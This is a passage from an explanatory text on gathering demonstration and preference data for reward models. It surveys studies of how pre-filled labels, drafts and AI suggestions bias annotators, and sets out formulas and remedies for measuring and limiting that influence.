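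Sometimes the draft being edited is also an expert demonstration. For example, one mathematician writes a proof, and a second removes an unnecessary lemma. The edited proof can serve as a demonstration by both experts, and the pair shows a small difference between two high-quality answers, which comparisons between policy outputs may rarely provide. But if software automatically labels every draft as the rejected answer, the first expert's proof gets the same label as the policy's failures, and DPO can then reduce its loss by making that proof less likely.

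A simple remedy is to add an answer from the policy, which gives three pairs: edited over original, original over policy, and edited over policy. The edit supports the first pair, while the other two rest on the usual assumption that the expert's answer is better than the policy's. The extra answer also adds the policy's own mistakes to the training data. If the second mathematician reads the proof carefully and changes nothing, that helps confirm that the demonstration is sound.

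### Combining demonstrations with judgments

Demonstrations and judgments leave out different information, which is a reason to collect both. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) gives the example of safety, where a model must learn exactly where acceptable behaviour ends. An expert's careful answer shows one point on the acceptable side, but a comparison between two borderline answers gives more information about where the boundary is.

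Ibarz and colleagues tested a combination of demonstrations and comparisons on nine Atari games. An experienced game tester supplied the demonstrations, usually a handful of complete games. The agent first learned to imitate them, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score, which the agent never saw.

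Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped greatly in four games, including the two where comparisons alone had failed, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. It made no significant difference in most of the other games, and it hurt performance in Enduro because the expert was a relatively poor player.

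The team also made extra training pairs automatically, by marking clips of the expert as better than clips of the early agent. These pairs improved results in three games where good play is hard to discover by accident. They worsened results in Breakout, because the expert never used the game's best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Nobody had checked the labels, so the reward model learned to prefer an inferior way of playing.

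The 2025 experiments by Metz and colleagues cover more kinds of feedback. They simulated six:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections
- *descriptions*, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations
- *descriptive preferences*, which compare two such groups

They trained a reward model on each type of feedback in ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one with a robot arm, and three with highway driving. Each dataset had 10,000 items, and they repeated the experiments with five datasets.

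Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents of any feedback type, but demonstrations did best in Swimmer, one of the movement tasks. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice. Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections followed the true reward less closely than the others did. In the Humanoid task, they still produced agents almost as good as the expert, so a successful agent doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate.

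Combining all six feedback types gave mixed results. The combination averaged the six reward models' predictions, either equally or with more weight on the models that were more certain. It matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, another movement task, but in Walker2d it was no better than the average of the single types, and sometimes worse. Early tests suggested that a well-chosen subset would do better than all six.

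These results show how much a reward model can learn from each type of feedback when the feedback is good. They are weaker evidence about the feedback people would provide. The simulated demonstrator is always the best available agent, and the simulated rater knows the true reward. The tests that include errors use random noise, which lacks the biases that human raters share. A description is an average of true rewards over a group of situations, and the team concedes that collecting such scores from people would be difficult. Each type of feedback also had the same number of items, although a person could rate thousands of clips in the time it takes to master one of these tasks.

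Ibarz's team repeated some of its experiments with human judges, and the results suggest how much the difference between human and simulated judges can matter. Human comparisons did better than simulated ones in one game, about as well in most, and clearly worse in three. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized the character's death, which costs no points. They also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed somewhere promising, but the agent then repeated those movements without getting anywhere. A simulated judge based on the score would make neither mistake. Neither team had the same people spend equal time demonstrating, correcting and comparing, so these results don't show how a developer with a fixed budget should divide it among the three.

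## How pre-filled labels and drafts change annotators' work

Developers often fill in part of an annotator's form in advance to save time. A labelling page may open with a model's suggestion already highlighted, or a translator's text box may already contain a machine translation. *Pre-filled content* is any label, score or text that is in place when the annotator begins.

An annotator who would rate an answer 3 out of 5 on a blank form might submit a 5 if the form arrives with a 5 filled in. One possible reason is *anchoring*, in which a value that someone has just seen pulls their judgment towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that this happens with numerical estimates even when the value is uninformative. Another possible reason is *saved effort*, since leaving the 5 is less work than changing it, even if the annotator still thinks the answer deserves a 3 or hasn't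 formed a view. Or the 5 may carry *real information*. Perhaps it came from a model that checked the facts, and seeing it led the annotator to notice a strength they had missed.

Real information improves the labels, while anchoring and saved effort can make them worse. All of them increase agreement with the suggestion, so agreement says little about quality. Suppose annotators copy the suggestion on a share k of yes-or-no items and judge the rest as they would on a blank form. If their own accuracy is a and the accuracy of the suggestions is s, then

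accuracy of the labels = k·s + (1 − k)·a

agreement with the suggestions = k + (1 − k)·m

where m is how often the annotators would have agreed with the suggestions anyway. Let a be 80% and k be 40%, with independent errors. Good suggestions, with s at 90%, raise accuracy to 84% and agreement from 74% to 84%. Poor suggestions, with s at 60%, lower accuracy to 72% and raise agreement from 56% to 74%. Agreement rises more in the bad case because there was more disagreement to remove.

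Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong suggestion on an item they would have got right unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports over-reliance in fact-checking, where raters who saw a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the items the model got wrong.

### Two parsers and the same sentences

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) used parsers to measure the influence of pre-filled labels. A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence by naming each word's part of speech, the other word it depends on, and the relation between the two. A parser's score is the percentage of words for which both the other word and the relation match a set of reference labels.

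The annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several more months of practice. The team took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and randomly assigned the students' roles for each sentence. One student labelled the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected those labels. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The team didn't tell the students where the labels came from. The corrections produced three sets of reference labels for the same sentences.

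| Starting point of the reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

With Turbo alone, the rise from 82.3 to 89.2 would have been hard to interpret, because the corrected labels might have been more accurate in general, or the students who made them might have followed the guidelines differently. If explanations like these were right, two equally good parsers would have gained about equally. But Turbo beat RBG by 4.3 points on labels corrected from Turbo's output and lost to it by 3.5 points on labels corrected from RBG's. The sentences were the same and who corrected what was random, so the starting labels must have caused the reversal.

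In the copying formula, Turbo's gain corresponds to a k of 0.39. The final labels look as if the students had accepted Turbo's output unread for 39% of the words and worked from a person's labels for the rest. The comparison set was also influenced by existing labels, since its correctors started from another student's labels and kept about 95% of them.

The students may have kept Turbo's labels where Turbo was right and a person would have been wrong, so the reversal doesn't show that the influence was harmful. To check this, the fifth student ranked the labels wherever the three sets differed, again without knowing their origin. The human-made label ranked above the one based on Turbo's output in 62–64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and above the one based on RBG's in 57–61%.

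The result depended heavily on whether the parsers agreed. Judges preferred the human-made label 74–85% of the time when a student had approved a label that only one parser proposed, but only 52–58% of the time when both parsers had proposed it. Suggestions shared by two different parsers seem informative enough to roughly offset the harm.

The judges had trained alongside the annotators and may have shared their habits, which would favour the human-made labels. Those labels also drew on two people's work, while the parser-based ones drew on only one person's. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method gives better labels for the same money. It also doesn't separate the effect of anchoring from that of saving effort. Students had to delete a marker on each line to approve it, so they couldn't skip a word by accident, but typing a correction still took longer than approving the label.

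An older experiment gave the opposite result on quality. The 1993 paper on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled text, reported that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and produced better labels. Annotators agreed on 96.5% of labels with the program's help and 92.8% without it. Annotators who correct the same output start in full agreement, so some of this difference would be expected even if the help didn't improve the labels. The annotators were also new to the work, and suggestions probably help beginners more than experts. Berzak and colleagues' more experienced students labelled text from the same collection from scratch and agreed on 94.8% of part-of-speech labels, which rose to 95.7% after other students corrected their work.

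### Majorities that follow the suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied labels that are more open to interpretation than grammar labels, with 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text, a line of text that named AI as the source, or highlighted options in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition.

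The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the crowdworkers also chose.

| Number who had to choose the label | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest figure for full consensus, 38%, came from the highlighted options.

Individual annotators may have accepted fewer than 80% of the suggestions, because these numbers come from majority votes, which can amplify an influence that all the annotators share. Suppose each person would choose a certain label with probability 0.4 unaided, but accepts a suggestion to use it half of the time and otherwise decides as before. The probability rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the chance that at least three of five people choose the label rises from 32% to 84%. Developers often use several annotators per item to protect against individual mistakes,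 but here the vote increases the suggestion's effect on the final label.

Saving clicks can't explain most of this effect. People who saw the suggestions as text still had to select every label themselves, and their majority labels matched GPT-4's suggestions about as often as those of people who saw highlighted options. A suggestion can still save annotators some thinking.

It is harder to rule out that GPT-4's suggestions gave annotators real information, since someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its author, gives an example from a batch of over 10,000 annotations. Annotators had missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, and a language model caught it. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have helped in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues had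 no correct answers to check the labels against, and the unaided crowdworkers often disagreed among themselves.

GPT-4's suggestions made a rare motive for vaccine decisions look common. When annotators worked without suggestions, their majority votes identified only four excerpts in which people said they based their decisions on data. When annotators saw the suggestions as text, that number rose to 19.

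The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its scores were measured in F1, the same measure of overlap that RM-NLHF uses to compare critiques. GPT-4's average was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. For one label, about trust in community organizations, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the human labels had changed. When the team repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, that model's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who lets a model pre-fill the labels in a test set and then evaluates the model on it will get a similarly inflated score.

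The suggestions saved no time. Unaided crowdworkers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took 66 to 79. The groups with suggestions also had to answer a short question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. These groups reported more confidence in their work, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group.

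### When disagreeing takes extra work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of saved effort directly by varying how much work it took to reject a suggestion. They had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the crowdworkers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

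People who had to enter the right figure when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but an analysis that adjusted for the crowdworkers' characteristics found no clear difference. The extra work changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number of mistakes. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a more accurate system, making rejection harder would lead people to accept fewer errors and would prevent more needless changes.

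When annotators of preference data accept a wrong suggestion, they add the suggesting model's own error to the training data. These errors are systematic, whereas accidentally rejecting a correct suggestion adds noise.

Beck and colleagues also draw on research on survey coders who check each other's work to list reasons for accepting a suggestion that have little to do with effort. People rely on rules of thumb, trust sources they like, and assume a suggestion has some logic behind it. Trust did seem to matter, since among crowdworkers who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong had almost no effect on how people treated later ones, so their existing attitudes seem to have mattered more than the system's early accuracy.

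People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing slips, such as two confused digits, but 31% of those they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules. Every participant saw suggestions, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own. Even so, the difference is a reason not to treat a reviewed label as proof that the reviewer understood the item.

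### Translations that began as drafts

A pre-filled draft can influence an annotator far more than a pre-filled label can, because the draft contains hundreds of small choices that nobody would call errors. Most of the evidence comes from *post-editing*, in which a translator corrects a machine translation.

*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited machine translations of news and subtitles with translations people made from scratch. In all six comparisons, the post-edited versions used a less varied vocabulary, by 1% to 5%. They also had a smaller share of content words such as nouns and verbs, and the order of their parts of speech was closer to that of the source language. The raw machine translations had an even less varied vocabulary, which suggests that post-editors remove some of the patterns of machine translation and leave others.

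Two of the three datasets have flaws that could produce such differences. In one, professionals did the post-editing while volunteers translated from scratch. In the other, the from-scratch translators worked from a Czech original and the post-editors from a version in another language. The third dataset, of Chinese news translated into English, has neither flaw and shows the same pattern, so the differences are probably real, though small. Its post-edited translations had a 4.8% less varied vocabulary than the from-scratch ones and were closer in length to the source sentences.

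The differences between post-edited translations and translations from scratch aren't necessarily faults. Toral treats a varied vocabulary as a sign of quality but concedes that technical translation also needs consistency. According to the earlier studies he reviews, post-edited translations have about as many errors as translations from scratch, or fewer. Participants in one study favoured from-scratch translations of a software manual by 63% to 37%, even though they ranked the post-edited ones higher for accuracy. But in another, crowdworkers ranked post-edited Wikipedia articles higher in all three languages tested.

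Post-editing also tends to be faster. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals translated English texts into six languages, either from scratch or by correcting the output of one of two machine translation systems. Post-editing was faster in every language. With Google Translate, the median gain in speed ranged from 32% for Vietnamese to 119% for Dutch. With a weaker open system, it ranged from 10% to 95%. The team didn't assess the quality of the final translations, so the study can't show whether post-editing lowered it.

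*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) measured both time and quality. Fifteen professionals produced Czech versions of English news, legal, audit and technical texts, translating some documents from scratch and correcting drafts of the others. Some drafts came from a human translator and the rest from 13 machine translation systems. Another 17 professionals then reviewed the results, fixed the remaining errors and rated their severity.

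Translating from scratch took an estimated 6.0 seconds per word, and correcting machine drafts took an average of 5.8. Drafts from seven of the 13 systems saved time, while the rest took longer to correct than translating from scratch. Correcting the human drafts took only 3.2 seconds per word. Reviewers' average severity rating per sentence, on a scale where 3 is critical, was 0.61 for translations from scratch and 0.51 overall. The best rating, 0.28, came from correcting drafts by a system that translates whole documents at once, but those corrections took 8.0 seconds per word. The drafts don't seem to have reduced accuracy, and carefully editing a good draft may produce the best translations without saving time.

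The study with six languages is probably the better guide to speed, because all of its translators worked both from scratch and from drafts on a large set of texts. Zouhar and colleagues had only 99 passages for each starting point, split among several translators, so one slow translator could change a system's average a lot. Drafts also save more time in translation than suggestions did in Schroeder and colleagues' labelling task, probably because typing a sentence takes much longer than ticking a box.

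The Czech study also found that two groups edited the same system's output to different degrees. The first group of professionals knew they might be correcting machine output. Their edited versions of the document-level system's drafts had a similarity of 0.80 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The team also slipped some of that system's uncorrected output in among the translations for the second group, who changed it much less (a similarity of 0.92), even though they rated its errors as more serious than those of any other material. The instructions differed, since the team asked the second group to fix only true errors and ignore personal preferences. But the amount of editing evidently depends on what people think their job is as well as on the draft. A model that learns quality from edit distance would score the same output very differently depending on which group had edited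 it.

These traces of the draft cause little trouble in a preference pair made from a draft and its edited version, because both versions contain them and they can't be the reason one is better. They matter more when a developer uses the edited text as a demonstration, because the policy will learn whatever habits of the drafting model the editor left in place.

### Drafts that change the writer's mind

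Someone writing an opinion can check a draft only against their own view, which the draft can change, whereas a translator can check a draft against the source text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), researchers asked 1,506 people to write about social media's effects on society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

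*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which an assistant suggested biased sentence completions. In a survey afterward, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant were closer to its position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

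*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their time reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They then developed the ideas the suggestions had introduced. They felt in full control because they could always change the text, and they didn't notice the influence. The suggestions affected which ideas the writers considered at all, which is a broader effect than anchoring on a single value.

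People may leave an AI-written draft mostly unchanged even when they are asked to edit it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, received an AI-written paragraph expressing those views, and were asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, and the median edited paragraph was 96% similar to the original. Many of the paragraphs may already have been accurate enough, but the study found that the AI's help distorted how others perceived the writers' opinions, so a writer's acceptance of a paragraph didn't guarantee that it was faithful.

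An AI assistant's suggestions may also influence annotators who write comments or demonstrations. If the assistant suggests that an answer is "thorough but too cautious", an annotator may adopt both the phrase and the opinion. Training a reward model to match annotators' written reasons would then partly train it to match the assistant's.

### What is known about preference labels

None of the labelling, translation and writing experiments collected preference pairs for a reward model. A pre-filled verdict on two answers would plausibly have similar effects, and there are reasons to expect strong ones. Annotators spend most of a comparison reading, so accepting the verdict without reading the answers could save them nearly all of the work. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some annotators form their preferences on the spot, and a filled-in verdict is an obvious cue for them.

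Copying pre-filled labels could also harm a reward model more than careless mistakes would. Suppose 60% of annotators working unaided prefer the shorter of two answers, a Bradley–Terry score difference of 0.41 in its favour. If a random 30% of their labels were swapped, the share would fall to 54% and the difference to 0.16, but the reward model would still favour the shorter answer. Now suppose a model that picks the longer answer 90% of the time pre-fills the verdicts, and annotators copy it on 30% of pairs. The share preferring the shorter answer becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%, and the difference becomes −0.20, so the reward model favours the longer answer, as the suggesting model does and the unaided annotators do not.

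*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset of human preferences. After some choices, a new page showed them the answer they had supposedly picked and asked them to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant, who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, went on to praise the rejected answer for being specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

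The 91% figure doesn't mean that participants had no real preference in those cases, because the page showed only one answer and they may have forgotten which text they had picked. The test also counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer wasn't their choice, so someone who noticed and said nothing, or who just criticized the answer, counted as fooled. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Many of the pairs were probably close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

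The swap also came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't measure whether seeing a verdict first changes what people choose. It does show that people readily write reasons for a verdict that isn't theirs, so if a developer pre-fills a verdict and asks for a written reason, the reason isn't evidence that the annotator reached the verdict independently.

Wu also trained reward models on the same dataset after swapping some of its labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive to errors, halving at about 16% wrong labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly eliminated the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact.

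That result is relevant because people are probably most open to a suggestion when two answers seem about equally good. However, Wu reversed every label among the close pairs, whereas a model that suggests labels would get many of them right. The experiment therefore shows that reward models are vulnerable to wrong labels on close pairs, but it doesn't measure how much harm pre-filled labels would do.

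AI annotators are also swayed by suggestions. Wu asked language models to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%. The models were older, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, so current models may behave differently.

Some preference data also suggests that outside help can improve labels. Skywork's annotators had search engines and AI assistants and produced more useful labels, which suggests that real information can outweigh the other effects when annotators look for it themselves. But the tools weren't the only difference in that comparison, and the Skywork team didn't test how much of the gain would remain if annotators had started with an assistant's verdict already filled in.

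## Measuring and limiting the influence of pre-filled content

A developer who pre-fills verdicts can estimate how often annotators simply adopt them by solving the copying formula for the share of copied labels. Write λ for that share, p for how often unaided annotators would agree with the suggestions, and q for how often annotators who see the suggestions agree with them. Then

q = λ + (1 − λ)p, which gives λ = (q − p) / (1 − p)

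In a hypothetical example where p is 0.40 and q is 0.82, λ is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.7. Without p, 82% agreement is very little evidence of how much annotators copy. They might copy nothing and share the model's view 82% of the time, or they might copy 82% of the suggestions but would have disagreed with all of them on their own.

To estimate p, the developer gives a random share of the annotators, the control group, a blank form for the same items. Both groups work at the same time, because people's work changes with practice. When agreement is high, errors in p affect λ less than errors in q do, so the control group can be fairly small. In the example, the margin of error on λ is about ±0.07 with 400 independent judgments in each group, and ±0.08 with only 100 in the control group. Schroeder and colleagues' majority labels give a λ of 0.7 to 0.8, which overstates the influence on each person.

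A developer can measure λ without a control group by randomly varying the suggestions. For the same pairs, the developer suggests answer A to a random half of the annotators and answer B to the other half. Let a be the share of annotators who would choose A unaided. Then λ + (1 − λ)a choose A when A is suggested, and (1 − λ)a choose A when B is suggested. The difference is λ, whatever a is. With λ at 0.7 and a at 0.6, the two shares are 88% and 18%. Berzak and colleagues used two parsers in much the same way. Many of the suggestions are deliberately bad, so the labels from such a test shouldn't go into the training data.

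Scores on a scale need a slightly different method. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made estimates from tissue images alone and then again with an AI recommendation. The researchers modelled the second estimate as a weighted sum of the first estimate and the recommendation, and found that the first estimate had only slightly more weight. If the weights were 0.55 and 0.45, for example, a rater who would have given a 3 but sees a 5 would give a 3.9. The recommendations shifted estimates whether following the AI would have improved them or made them worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

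None of these methods shows why annotators moved toward the suggestions. An annotator who copies 70% of the suggestions unread has the same λ, 0.7, as one who checks every suggestion and adopts the 70% that are correct, though only the second is learning from them. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs items with known answers and has to calculate λ separately for correct and incorrect suggestions. The two values will be the same if annotators copy blindly, but λ will be much higher for correct suggestions if they are learning.

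### Suggestions from the current reward model

A developer can most easily get suggestions from its existing reward model, which can pick the better answer in each new pair. But the new labels will then repeat many of the model errors they are meant to correct.

Suppose that for some type of pair, the reward model always scores the longer answer higher, while 80% of unaided annotators prefer the shorter one. With λ at 0.7, only 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of the new labels favour the shorter answer. A reward model trained on these labels would score the longer answer 1.15 higher, whereas one trained on unaided labels would score the shorter answer 1.39 higher. The new model therefore suggests the longer answer again in the next round, and the share stays at 24% for as long as the cycle continues. Most labels will favour the shorter answer only if (1 − λ) × 0.8 is more than one half, so λ must be below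 0.375.

The error is permanent here because the form always shows the answer the model rates most probable. If the developer instead sampled each suggestion from the model's probabilities, the error would be multiplied by λ each round. A model that initially picked the shorter answer 20% of the time would pick it 38% of the time after one round, then 51%, then 59%. Random sampling would also supply the variation needed to measure λ, but annotators would see more suggestions that the model rates as probably wrong.

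Shared suggestions also make agreement between annotators a poor measure of certainty. Suppose the model is right on 80% of pairs and each annotator is right 80% of the time unaided, with independent errors. At a λ of 0.7, individual labels are still right 80% of the time, so there appears to be no loss in quality.

| Three annotators per pair | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 76% |
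| Odds that a unanimous label is right | 64 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Majority label is right | 90% | 82% |

When annotators copy pre-filled content, unanimous labels become more common and much less reliable. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs, or gives them extra weight, would favor many pairs on which every annotator copied the same mistake.

A reward model can influence its own training data even if annotators never see its outputs. When Liu and colleagues assembled the Skywork data, the last stage did not relabel a pair if its existing label matched the current best reward model's preference. This check misses errors that the label and the model share. To counter this, the team trained a separate reward model on human-verified labels only. One filter kept a pair only if its label matched the preference of that model and of either the language-model judges or the current best reward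 model.

An earlier stage focused relabelling on the reward model's mistakes. The team tested the model on human-verified pairs and, for each pair it got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs to relabel. For a pair the model got right with 90% confidence, they retrieved only one. This method depends on human labels that the reward model didn't influence, because the model would appear to make few mistakes on labels copied from its own suggestions.

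### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Preference pairs rarely have a known correct answer, so the best evidence on what to show raters comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (first appeared October 2025), Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies to real users. Three specially trained raters had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer.

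The team built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Unassisted crowdworkers were individually right on 75.1%, and their majority verdicts were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

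The team then tested whether the AI could help people with these 280 hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than the people did. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
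| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the other two in its row.) The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so the overall gain was small and not statistically significant. Raters over-relied on the AI despite a warning on the page that its output could be misleading.

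For raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, λ was about 0.5 when the verdict was right and 0.3 when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still adopted many wrong verdicts. For raters who saw only the search results and quotes, λ was about 0.3 when the AI was right and about zero when it was wrong. They moved towards the AI's conclusion only when it was right, although they never saw that conclusion.

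Search results without the selected quotes made no clear difference (68.7%). A verdict shown with a confidence score caused over-reliance, while the effect of a verdict alone was just short of statistical significance. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is well supported, but the benefit of showing only evidence is less certain, because that display was the only one of nine to produce a significant improvement and wasn't significantly better than most of the others.

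The best combination reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and the majority verdict of people who saw only the evidence decided the rest. This beat the AI alone by 3.6 percentage points and the same arrangement with unaided people by 2.0. However, the unaided ratings came from an earlier round, and previous participants could join the later one, so some of the 2-point gain may reflect practice. The team also chose the 62% confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

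The benefit of assistance disappeared in a further round with the same pool of raters. By then individual raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%, perhaps because they had practised or because the better raters kept coming back. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant that helps new annotators will still help them months later. A stronger fact-checker would also change the results, probably by leaving fewer sentences on which people do better than the AI.

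For preference labels, an evidence-only display would show the result of running each answer's code, or a passage from a source an answer cites, without stating which answer is better. Nobody has tested this in the same way. It would also help little with a poem, where there is hardly any evidence to show apart from the poem itself.

### Other remedies and what they cost

Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to do much to limit the influence of pre-filled content. Google DeepMind offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong was 67.1%, up from 61.4%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them as much as before. Beck and colleagues offered a smaller bonus to the most accurate tenth of their crowdworkers, and it made no meaningful difference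 to how many wrong figures people accepted.

A more promising remedy is to have annotators judge first and see the suggestion afterwards. In *WhoSaidIt*, the language-learning company Duolingo revealed a model's output only after annotators had made their initial judgments. Suggestions can still be useful at that stage for finding labels that annotators missed. When the original annotators applied a label, they were right more than 90% of the time for eight of the nine labels, but they often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged. During quality control, a senior expert reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Duolingo had annotators judge first as a precaution and didn't compare this order with any other.

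In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled social media posts, saw an AI's labels, and could then revise their own. On average they changed 16% of their labels, and 52% of their final labels still differed from the AI's. Even if every change was towards the AI, they adopted its label in at most about a quarter of the cases where they had disagreed. That is far below the 70% or more implied by Schroeder and colleagues' majority labels. But the tasks were different, several participants found the AI's labels inconsistent, and the study had no group that saw the AI's labels first.

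Judging before seeing the suggestion takes as long as labelling from scratch, plus the time for a second look, so it gives up any saving from pre-filling. But the developer gets both labels. The first labels supply p without extra work and are safe to use as independent votes. The revisions show where the suggestion changed someone's mind, and an expert can check whether a sample of them were improvements.

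Hiding the source of a suggestion takes almost no effort, but there is little reason to expect it to help much. The aim is to stop people from trusting or distrusting a verdict because it came from an AI. Schroeder and colleagues found heavy uptake of suggestions whether or not the page named AI as the source. People can also guess where a text came from. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions, and could still tell the two apart without a source label. Some participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) suspected that AI had written comments labelled as human because they seemed too polished, while typos led others to think a human had written comments labelled as AI. A bare verdict such as "A is better" has no style that could reveal its source, so hiding the source is at least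 feasible, but people can still copy the verdict.

Showing annotators several alternatives might weaken the influence of any one suggestion. One of the DeepMind groups saw two complete arguments for each sentence, one that it was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of the unaided group. They had twice as much to read as any other group, which takes more of an annotator's time, and they may have ignored the arguments. The team also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better version might help.

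The last option is to have people label some items from scratch. If a pre-filled item takes 60% as long as a blank one, labeling a tenth of the items from scratch adds about 7% to the total time. If pre-filling saves no time, as in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, labeling from scratch adds none. These labels supply p and provide a test set that isn't biased toward the model that made the suggestions.

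The unaided labels won't repair the rest of the data, however. In the example where the reward model wrongly prefers longer answers, making a tenth of the labels unaided raises the share favouring the shorter answer from 24% to only 30%. Nearly half of the labels would have to be unaided before most of them favoured the shorter answer. A small unaided share is best used to detect the problem. The developer can then stop pre-filling the kinds of pairs where the two sets of labels diverge. Most developers should adopt this remedy first, because without it they can't tell whether the others are working.

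### Influence that developers want

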